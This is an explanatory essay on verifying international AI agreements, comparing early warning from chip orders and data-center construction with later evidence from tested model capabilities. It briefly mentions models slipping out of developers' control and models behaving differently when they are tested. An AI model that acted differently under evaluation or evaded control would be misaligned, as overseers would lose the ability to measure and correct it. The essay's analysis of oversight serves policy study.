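# Early warning from AI inputs versus late confirmation from demonstrated capabilities

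## What an AI agreement needs to be warned about, and when the evidence appears

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would bind states to rules about how they build or use the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. No treaty yet limits how powerful a system a state may build. Much of the research on what such a treaty would need is about verification, which means checking whether the other parties keep their promises. This matters because a government has little reason to hold back if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

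*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two violations that an agreement might have to detect, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs. An unauthorized data center could be a building with more computing capacity than the agreement allows. A training run is the computation, usually lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. Its size is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so ten thousand of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That was the approximate size of the largest runs as of 2024, according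 to Wasil and colleagues. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation ("compute") above which a rule applies. For example, a developer who exceeds it might need a license or might have to stop.

The worry is about what a model can do, such as finding holes in the software that runs a power grid, helping someone design a pathogen, or slipping out of its developers' control. Compute is used as a proxy for these capabilities because people can count it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general task for AI diplomacy, that of turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, gives four reasons for choosing compute: frontier training requires it, it takes up physical space, its owner can deny it to others,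 and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Existing techniques for examining a model's inner workings, by contrast, cannot yet reliably prove anything to another party.

Wasil and colleagues ask that verification supply "early and reliable warning signs". They call a warning early if it comes before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation would be very likely to trigger it. These definitions address violations that are missed or detected too late, but not false alarms. An alarm triggered by every new data center would satisfy both definitions, but governments would soon ignore it. A workable standard therefore has to limit false alarms as well as missed violations.

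### From the chip order to the release

The first sign of a frontier model is usually an order for tens of thousands of chips, placed by the developer or by the cloud company that will rent it capacity. Orders that large leave customs records and involve large payments. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments look for surges in imports far beyond what a region's declared facilities need, and that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. A buyer who wants to stay hidden can use shell companies, settle for older chips or buy from a domestic factory.

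It is also easy to read too much into chip orders. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent remarked on how few H200s, the best Nvidia chips that US licenses allow Chinese buyers, China was ordering. He said China was trying to build up its own chip industry but was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may be right, but orders would also be low if Chinese factories were already meeting the demand, or if Chinese firms were renting computing power abroad, which the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict that same week.

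The next stage to monitor is chip production, which is concentrated in a small number of places. The leading factories depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. By counting those machines and measuring the floor area, an inspector can calculate the maximum number of chips a plant could produce, but not whose data centers the chips end up in. Built-in location trackers would show where chips go, but only if manufacturers agreed to fit them, and the chips already in circulation have none.

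Data centers are hard to hide during construction, which can take a year or more. Commercial satellites can resolve details smaller than a meter, including specialized cooling units and equipment deliveries, and infrared images show the chips' heat once they are running. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan its inspections of nuclear sites. But a determined state could build underground, pump the waste heat into a lake, put the chips inside a power plant where their electricity use would not stand out, or spread them over many small sites. Even if a site is not disguised, the main question remains whether its chips are training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one, since the same chips can do both.

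The start of a training run hardly changes what can be seen from outside. An analyst can estimate how much computation a site performs from the electricity it draws, though Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. Finer evidence comes from inside the building, through activity logs on the chips, the developer's records, and interviews with staff. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers could check, now or soon, how compute is split between training and use. It also describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before starting a large run, and companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notice before granting access. A declared run is one that a developer or state reports to the agreement's verifiers, ideally in advance.

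The main training run rarely produces the finished product. In post-training, developers train the model further, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems, and connect it to tools such as a web browser. They can do this on machines that are already running, without new buildings or shipments that would reveal the work. Testing overlaps with post-training and yields the first direct evidence of what the model can do.

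Access to that evidence depends on the developer and its government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American arrangements as of July 2026. A June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, for classified tests that focus on hacking ability. Participation is voluntary, and the benchmark used to decide which models the process covers is secret. Officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has most of the government's testing expertise, to pause publication of its evaluations while the order takes effect. China has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. A foreign government would therefore learn little at this stage, even about a rival that tests its models thoroughly.

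Between testing and release, a developer can use the model internally to write code or run experiments for the next model. Outsiders won't know about this unless an employee tells them. Wasil and colleagues leave to future work the problem of detecting forbidden uses, including AI research that might set off uncontrolled development. Release ends the secrecy, because anyone with access can then test the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can also copy it, and no government can later recall the copies.

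### Lead time and response window

Chip orders and building sites are early indicators, which are inputs to AI development that can be observed before any resulting model exists. Demonstrated capability is what people have seen a trained model do, in tests or in use. Governments that act on early indicators have time to respond, but they have to guess what the inputs are for. An order for ten thousand chips is about equally consistent with a forbidden training run, a chatbot for office workers or a weather-forecasting service. Tests of a finished model remove much of the guesswork, but by then little time remains.

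Two intervals measure that time. Lead time runs from the appearance of an indicator to the existence of the capability it points to. The response window runs from the detection of a possible violation to the moment when action can no longer prevent the harm. The two differ because nobody detects an indicator the instant it appears, and because a capability may exist for a while before it does irreversible damage:

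*response window = lead time − delay in detection + time from capability to irreversible harm*

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a state orders chips 18 months before it will have a forbidden model, customs analysts notice after 6 months, and action would still help for 1 month after the model exists. The response window is 13 months. If the only evidence is instead a test of the finished model, with results two weeks after completion, the lead time is zero and the window is about two weeks. In that time governments would have to agree on what the test showed, choose a response and carry it out. They would also be acting against a file that its owner can copy, whereas a year earlier they could have delayed a chip shipment.

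David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change its course easily but do not know enough about its effects to know which changes to make. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could still correct once they learned more. This advice applies fairly directly to early indicators. If a suspicion turns out to be wrong, a request for an explanation will have done little harm, but sanctions will have done a great deal.

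The AI case differs from Collingridge's in one respect. He had in mind effects that nobody could foresee, but when chips are ordered, the buyer already knows roughly what they are for and could tell the other parties. Honest disclosure can therefore settle the purpose of an order, though the resulting model's abilities stay uncertain, even to the buyer, until someone tests it.

### Capping development or only promising warning

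What counts as a violation depends on the agreement. If an agreement caps development, an oversized run or data center is itself a violation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China go on competing and promise only to keep each other informed. In his example, each side must declare in advance any run that uses more than a set amount of computation on covered chips, and such a run is prohibited only if it is undeclared or unmonitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the evidence suggested a violation. Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap" but still a useful one, because it makes surprises less damaging without asking anyone to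 stop.

Under a cap, a government that sees an early indicator, such as a rival's large chip order, has to guess whether a forbidden run will follow. Under Daley's deal, it can check whether the rival's declarations account for the chips, which is closer to bookkeeping. False alarms would probably do less harm too, because the usual result would be a query from the secretariat. But a warning deal doesn't prevent dangerous runs. A state that declares one and then carries it out has complied, and its rival gains only time to prepare.

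Daley says states would want even this much only under three conditions. Both must expect development to continue, neither can believe that a small temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency counter-mobilization must outweigh any gain from concealment. If a large enough lead in frontier AI proves decisive, the leader has no incentive to take part.

He also recalls the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban depended on inspections. The Soviet Union had proposed three a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than seismologists' calculations. The treaty of that year left out underground tests. Chip orders and building sites pose the same difficulty,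 and even with better satellites, governments will still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

By late 2026 diplomats had reached neither bargain. The Beijing summit of May 2026 led to a US-China dialogue on AI, and in September the two governments agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but did not make clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10 Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*,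 2026). Incident alerts and pre-release tests both come late in a model's development, so a government that relied on them would learn nothing about the chips its rival was assembling for the next model.

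## The case for acting on chip purchases and data-center construction

People who want governments to act on early indicators first point to AI's hardware, which is bulky enough for outsiders to count and depends on critical parts that few companies make. A government can also hold back a shipment or a building permit before any dangerous model exists, and release the shipment if its suspicion turns out to be wrong.

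Spending on large data centers is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates the capital cost of a large data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, with roughly two thirds going to servers and networking. Anyone spending that much has to deal with chip makers, banks, builders and an electricity supplier, any of which may disclose the project.

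High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck in the supply chain, besides the chip factories and lithography machines described earlier. AI chips need stacks of this memory beside the processor to feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, China's largest AI chip developer. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. So a shortage of one component can limit how fast even a rich and determined state builds. But Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to a factor of 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows, which is one reason advocates give for acting soon.

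Early indicators also don't depend on a rival's consent. A government can buy satellite images and read trade records on its own, but it would need the rival's consent to test an unreleased model. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute that would work without any agreement.

### A treaty that counts chips

In 2025 a group of researchers drafted an international agreement that applies this reasoning in close to its most extreme form. It aims to prevent the premature development of artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, because they think it could lead to human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under monitoring, with inspectors checking that developers used only approved methods. Members would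 track AI chips, including those already sold, and verify how they were used. They would also restrict research that might lead to superintelligence by other routes. Existing AI models would stay in use.

Both limits are low. On the assumptions used earlier, a thousand H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and ten would reach 10²². The largest training runs of 2024 had already used well over ten times the upper limit. The drafters set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict the scale at which a dangerous capability will appear. The world loses some useful products if a limit is too low, but if it is too high, someone may train a dangerous model before anyone knows of the mistake, and a trained model is very hard to undo.

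The drafters add that verification becomes harder once such a model exists. Until then, inspectors need to watch only the chips that could train it. Afterwards they would have to watch every chip that could run it, which would mean more chips and more intrusive inspections. The low thresholds also leave a margin for better algorithms, which the drafters estimate cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Delay also makes chips harder to count, since more of them spread to more places. The drafters thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet in 2025, but that governments might build them once they saw what was at stake.

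The drafters also considered a stricter option, dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. Breakout time is how long a state that decides to break an agreement needs to reach the forbidden capability, and it is short if the state already has the chips. The drafters preferred to leave the chips running and rely on monitoring, so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. They concede that the political will for even this less strict version is missing, and propose to begin with transparency measures.

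The 10²⁴ limit is low enough that a satellite analyst would have little hope of spotting a cluster just big enough to break it. A thousand H100s with their servers draw a little over a megawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may sit inside existing city buildings and show none of the usual signs. Finding a cluster near the limit would require chip accounting, which helps explain why the drafters insist on locating old chips as well as registering new ones. Satellite images are better suited to finding the big projects, which could exceed the limit by the widest margin.

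### How much warning construction gives

For large American data centers, Epoch AI dates when land is first cleared, when the site first shows signs of operating, and when the whole campus can draw one gigawatt. Across the sites it examined, including xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate, the time from first clearing land to reaching one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Some of the gigawatt dates are projections, so the range partly reflects builders' plans.

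Epoch AI uses rules of thumb for the final steps before a data center starts operating. It assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, the usual time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the estimated date until there is evidence of both. It also assumes that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold.

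These intervals overlap because chips arrive while workers are still fitting out the building. How much warning a government gets depends on which sign it notices. If it sees construction begin, it may have years before the machines start. If it sees only the finished roof, it has about five months, and if it learns only of the chip sale, about three. The training run adds weeks or months. An order would give more notice than a sale, but buyers rarely publish their orders.

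One gigawatt is also an arbitrary point at which to call a campus complete. Campuses open building by building, and a developer can start training in the first while the fourth is still under construction. For an agreement with a low compute threshold, the relevant date is when the first building starts operating, which comes before the campus reaches a gigawatt. These dates are somewhat uncertain. Free low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days when clouds don't block the view, but the sharp images needed to recognize equipment are sporadic, and permits describe a project only at particular moments.

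The lead-time calculation applies only to new capacity. If a state uses an existing large data center for a forbidden training run, there is no construction to observe, and this indicator provides no lead time. Advocates propose tracking existing chips to address this, but that requires inspectors on the ground.

### From cooling fans to chip counts

Nearly all the electricity a chip consumes turns into heat. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or around the walls. This equipment, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby substation, distinguishes them from warehouses and factories. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans on images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. It then estimates how much heat each unit can remove, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds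 of cooling products.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

Two further steps lead from heat to chips. IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers themselves:

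*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × server and network overhead)*

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The overhead in the second formula accounts for everything in the racks other than AI chips, and Epoch AI often sets it at 1.74. At that value, a site with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at one kilowatt would hold about 57,000 chips.

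The type of chip is the least reliable part of the estimate, because satellite images can't show it. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying a quarter earlier. If the 57,000 chips are Nvidia B200s, each with about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, the site has about 144,000 H100-equivalents. The fans on the roof would look the same if the building were filled with H100s, which use about 0.7 kilowatts each, but the total would be about 82,000.

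Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts usually means between 71 and 140. In the two cases where the analysts could learn the real cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. Where they had some other figure to compare with, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These errors are much smaller than the factor of two in either direction that the specifications alone allow. But the model's errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI tuned it using the same reference data, which partly explains the good fit. The factor of 1.4 also covers only power, and a wrong guess about the chips would add further error.

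Estimates of a data center's power based on its cooling equipment can be badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. They applied a formula that did not hold for condensers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI caught the error because the number was absurd, but an error that inflated the estimate by half might well have gone unnoticed. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside to count, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own chips. A state that wanted to hide its computing capacity could copy this design, although Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips get hotter.

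Epoch AI estimates that its data-center database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It calculates this share by comparing the sites it has located with estimates of total chip sales. Most of the missing compute is probably in ordinary data centers. Many of these are likely to be small, or outside the United States, where Epoch AI has looked less, or in places that publish no permits. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should find more than a research group working mostly from public sources. Still, the best public census cannot yet show that a given country has no undeclared data centers, which is what an inspector would most want to know.

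### Reading a site in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI has tested its methods mostly on American sites, where companies file permits and talk to reporters. There would be less public information about a rival's data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the same methods to a Huawei campus in northern China, relying mainly on satellite images.

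The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers than the others, so Cottier and Bye excluded it as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found four apparently complete buildings with cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three seemed to be running. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and another showed colored "ghosts" on the fans, a sign that the blades were turning.

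Cottier and Bye inferred which chips Horinger uses from Huawei's estimated sales over time, assuming a four-month lag between sale and deployment. This gave them about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. They then checked the result against total supply. Huawei had sold some 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have used about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in China. Colossus 2, the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity.

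The 90% interval around the estimate of 81,000 runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Whether that is precise enough depends on the threshold. If every chip worked on one run at the efficiency assumed earlier, Horinger would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours, with a range of about 5 to 19 hours across the interval. Under an agreement with that limit, the uncertainty hardly matters because the site would need inspectors in any case. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the time would range from three weeks to nearly three months, and analysts could reasonably disagree about how urgent the problem was. The low thresholds in the 2025 draft therefore make large sites easier to judge, although they also make small sites harder to find.

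The construction record also indicates the lead time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated history of the site, places the first land clearing in October 2023 and the first working building in June 2025, 20 months later. The second and third buildings followed in May and August 2026. This is slow by American standards, and a foreign government watching from the start would have had ample time to ask what the buildings were for.

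Anyone watching the construction might still have misjudged when the buildings would start running. In February 2025, two of them looked almost equally far along, except that one lacked several cooling towers. One was running by June, but the other took until May 2026. The same history lists the three working buildings at 170 megawatts of IT power and all four at 216. The cooling equipment suggested 286 for the four, but the lower figure reflects reports that about 76% of racks in the area were in use. The fans indicate how much heat a building can shed, but the owner may not have filled it yet.

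### Projects that slip and tenants nobody can name

Critics of early indicators say, with good evidence, that much of what companies announce is delayed or never appears. FAS compared announcements with satellite images of a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies. The second phase of Fairwater paused in January 2025. At Horinger, one report suggests a future campus of as many as 50 buildings, but in August 2026 Epoch AI could see only one new building under construction. A government that treated press releases as warnings would often prepare for compute that arrived late or not at all.

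One response is to track construction instead of announcements. Epoch AI lists a planned data center only after construction has started and only if it seems likely to be finished. This excludes empty announcements, but it limits the forecast to two or three years. Listed projects can also still be delayed, as the buildings at Horinger show. For early warning, a delay is the less harmful kind of error because it gives governments more time than they expected. It does cause trouble if they have already imposed sanctions over a building that then stands empty.

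Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI hardware, raised a more basic objection in late 2024. They argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to extract the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. FAS accepts that cameras can't see through roofs, but defends the images as an independent check on construction and a source of broad capacity estimates. The work at Horinger suggests that both views are about right. Cottier and Bye could tell a large AI site from an ordinary one, and could place it well below Colossus 2, but their chip count could be off by a factor of two.

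Images can't show what a data center is used for, however high their resolution. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger for both training and using large models. Even for American sites that it understands well, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who the user is, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud providers under terms that are often secret. The user may also be in another country, since Chinese firms can generally rent Nvidia chips legally in Southeast Asia as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Counting only the data centers in China would miss that capacity.

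Those who favor early action answer that an indicator only needs to justify asking questions. Under an agreement like the 2025 draft, members would have to declare their chips, so an undeclared data center would be a violation however it was used, and inspectors could go inside the declared ones. This is a good answer where there are inspectors, but a government with satellites and no treaty would have to guess what a data center is used for.

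### Chips that go missing

Smuggling casts doubt on the claim that chips can be counted. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and customs officers, prosecutors and Nvidia's compliance staff all help enforce the rules, yet estimates of how many chips got through still differ enormously.

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) says the company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not locate the other 50,000. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators, but two of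 them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not give a number. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

So the manufacturer itself, dealing with one of its biggest customers in the region, could not at first account for more than a third of the chips. The totals for China as a whole are even rougher. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into the country. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, puts the amount of restricted Nvidia hardware that ended up there at more than 1.5 gigawatts, which is something like a million chips at one to two kilowatts per chip, servers included. The two figures may cover different periods and routes, but a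 verifier would have trouble deciding which to use. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

Advocates can point out that the smugglers left plenty of traces. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the investigative nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to map the likely routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity in a country that has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the available data centers could have seen that something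 was wrong.

On this reading, the indicators worked, and the fault lay with the people who sold the chips or did not ask where the chips were going. That is probably fair for the largest cases. It also suggests that an agreement would need someone with no stake in the sales whose job is to compare chip orders with data centers. But the known cases are only the ones that were discovered, so they are weak evidence of how many careful smugglers there were.

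The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much AI compute a state could hide if it made a serious effort. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The analysis behind it assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins and that both governments act competently. The project gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could then acquire without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence of a violation. The project stresses that its members disagreed about the modeling and that much uncertainty remains.

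This small share is still a large number of chips, because the scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by the start of 2029. The project's median for the hidden stock was 1.5 million, more than all of Colossus 2 in November 2026, and one branch of the story assumes a covert project with about 500,000. Even 500,000 could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. Public trackers are also far too coarse to detect an error of 1%, because more than half of the world's compute is still missing from Epoch AI's map. Intelligence agencies might have plenty of hints about such a project without unambiguous evidence, and their governments would have to decide whether to act on them.

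The danger from hidden chips depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. If the world capped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as the 2025 draft proposes, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit about five hundredfold in a month and would be far ahead of any lawful developer. The AI Futures Project prefers to let declared projects keep adding compute while holding back new algorithms. It reasons that algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects, so a covert project with less than 1% of the world's compute would fall steadily behind. The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that this builds up "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use all the extra chips for the forbidden research if the deal broke down.

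## The case for waiting for demonstrated capabilities

People who would wait for demonstrated capabilities want restrictions to depend on what a model can do, and they accept a later warning in return for a more accurate one. Chips do no harm until somebody uses them to train or run a model that can do something harmful, so a government could know exactly how many chips were in a rival's data center and still not know whether anyone was in danger.

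One argument for waiting is that most large data centers do ordinary work, so a government that blocks a multibillion-dollar project on suspicion does great damage to an owner who has probably done nothing wrong. Rules about inputs can also be too lenient. A rule based on a compute threshold does not cover a model trained below it, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, whereas a capability rule would.

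The other argument is that demonstrated capabilities are more persuasive than evidence from inputs. A halt to training or a round of sanctions would need support from several governments, each with companies that stand to lose money. Analysts who infer a chip count from cooling fans have to defend every assumption. A demonstration is easier to share, because engineers from another country can give the model the same task and watch whether it breaks into the test network. Someone who thinks AI risk is exaggerated could dismiss a photograph of a building site, but would find a successful break-in harder to ignore.

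### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the best-known version of this idea, presenting it as a way to prepare for AI's risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. A few months later, Karnofsky (2024) gave the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have protective measures Y in place or delay the model. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the company will hold it back until it can protect the weights from theft and block such requests.

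Conditional commitments can help people who disagree about AI risk agree on a response. In his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Karnofsky pointed out that they need not settle whether major risks are close, only what they would do if certain situations arose. A skeptic who expects the capability never to appear can sign without expecting to have to act. Choosing the response in advance also saves time later, which matters a great deal if the warning comes only once the model exists.

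Companies took up the idea first. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) recounts that sixteen of them agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to assess the risks of their frontier models, before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published fairly detailed frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of capability levels and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on company frameworks of this kind.

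Anthropic gave up the automatic pause on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky himself, by then at Anthropic, argued for the change. An insider's defense of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap and provides for risk reports with outside review.

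This history is stronger evidence against one-sided promises than against conditional rules. If a treaty also bound its competitors, Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause would largely disappear. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024) calls for such a treaty, under which the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries would decide when capabilities are too close to a loss of control. One reader complained that this postpones the crucial detail. The complaint seems fair, since governments would be arguing over where the line falls while one of them already had a model near it.

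A company that sets its own thresholds can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new versions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, both adopted since the previous report. Revision can improve a badly drafted rule, but treaty partners would want a say in it. They would also want to check the company's safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-focused commentary on the same document, notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the classifiers guarding against chemical and biological misuse.

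### Why a test gives only a lower bound

The case for waiting depends on evidence about capabilities being reliable and arriving in time to be useful. The evidence is reliable when a model succeeds, since a model that breaks into a test network is able to break into such networks. Failure is much weaker evidence of what a model can't do. The testers may have worded the task badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon, and the model might have managed some other task that they never tried. Models may also behave differently when they are tested. The hardest task a model has completed is therefore a lower bound on its ability, but a state that wants to show it has obeyed a capability limit needs an upper bound.

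It has become hard to establish an upper bound on what the most capable AI models can do. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But METR could not establish an upper bound on the model's capabilities from these tests, because it did not have enough difficult tasks ready to use.

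By September, METR (2026) was relying primarily on information from Anthropic to assess the next model, Mythos 5.1. This information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and METR added a few tests of its own. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew.

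### How a crossing goes unnoticed

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It places every AI system on a single scale of danger, where the system's true level, D, is hidden from testers. Each test is aimed at one level on the scale, and the testers' estimate of D is the highest level at which a test has detected danger. Tests aimed above D always come back negative, so the estimate can fall below D but never exceed it.

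The quality of the tests enters through a sensitivity function, r(u), which gives the rate at which tests near level u detect a danger that is really there. Over a very short stretch of the scale, of length du, the tests succeed with probability r(u)du and miss with probability 1 − r(u)du. Suppose a treaty sets a threshold at level T and the true danger has risen past it to D. The testers fail to notice only if every test between T and D misses. Multiplying all those small chances of missing gives

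*probability of missing the crossing = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from T to D*

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(D − T)). Once D is well above zero, the estimate is then about 1/k below the true level on average.

In the first example, the scale ends at 10, the threshold is at 5, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. The published results correspond to k = 2 for the stronger tests and k = 0.5 for the weaker ones. By the time danger reaches 10, the weaker tests have an 8% chance of not having detected the crossing, since exp(−2.5) is about 0.08. When they do detect it, they are on average 1.5 steps late, where a step is the time danger takes to rise one level. The stronger tests almost always detect the crossing, on average half a step late.

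These good results assume that the tests work equally well at every level. Bova and colleagues next let the sensitivity drop to 0.1 above level 6, as if nobody had funded harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to about 41% with the weaker tests and 9% with the stronger ones. If the threshold is at level 8, where testing is poor, the chance is 82% for both. The average delay hardly reflects these misses, because it leaves out crossings that are never detected. For the weaker tests it even falls, from 1.5 steps to 1.27.

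A treaty would need good tests above its threshold, at levels no model has yet reached. But relying only on those tests is risky. If testers neglect everything below level 6, they see no upward trend as danger approaches the threshold at 5, and they notice the crossing about one step later than they would with even coverage. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests near the current frontier and much harder ones. They expect competition to discourage this, because a developer hurrying to release has little reason to pay for tests its models cannot yet pass. In their simulation, early investment makes the estimates accurate for a while, but large errors then appear just past the threshold, when people have learned to trust the tests.

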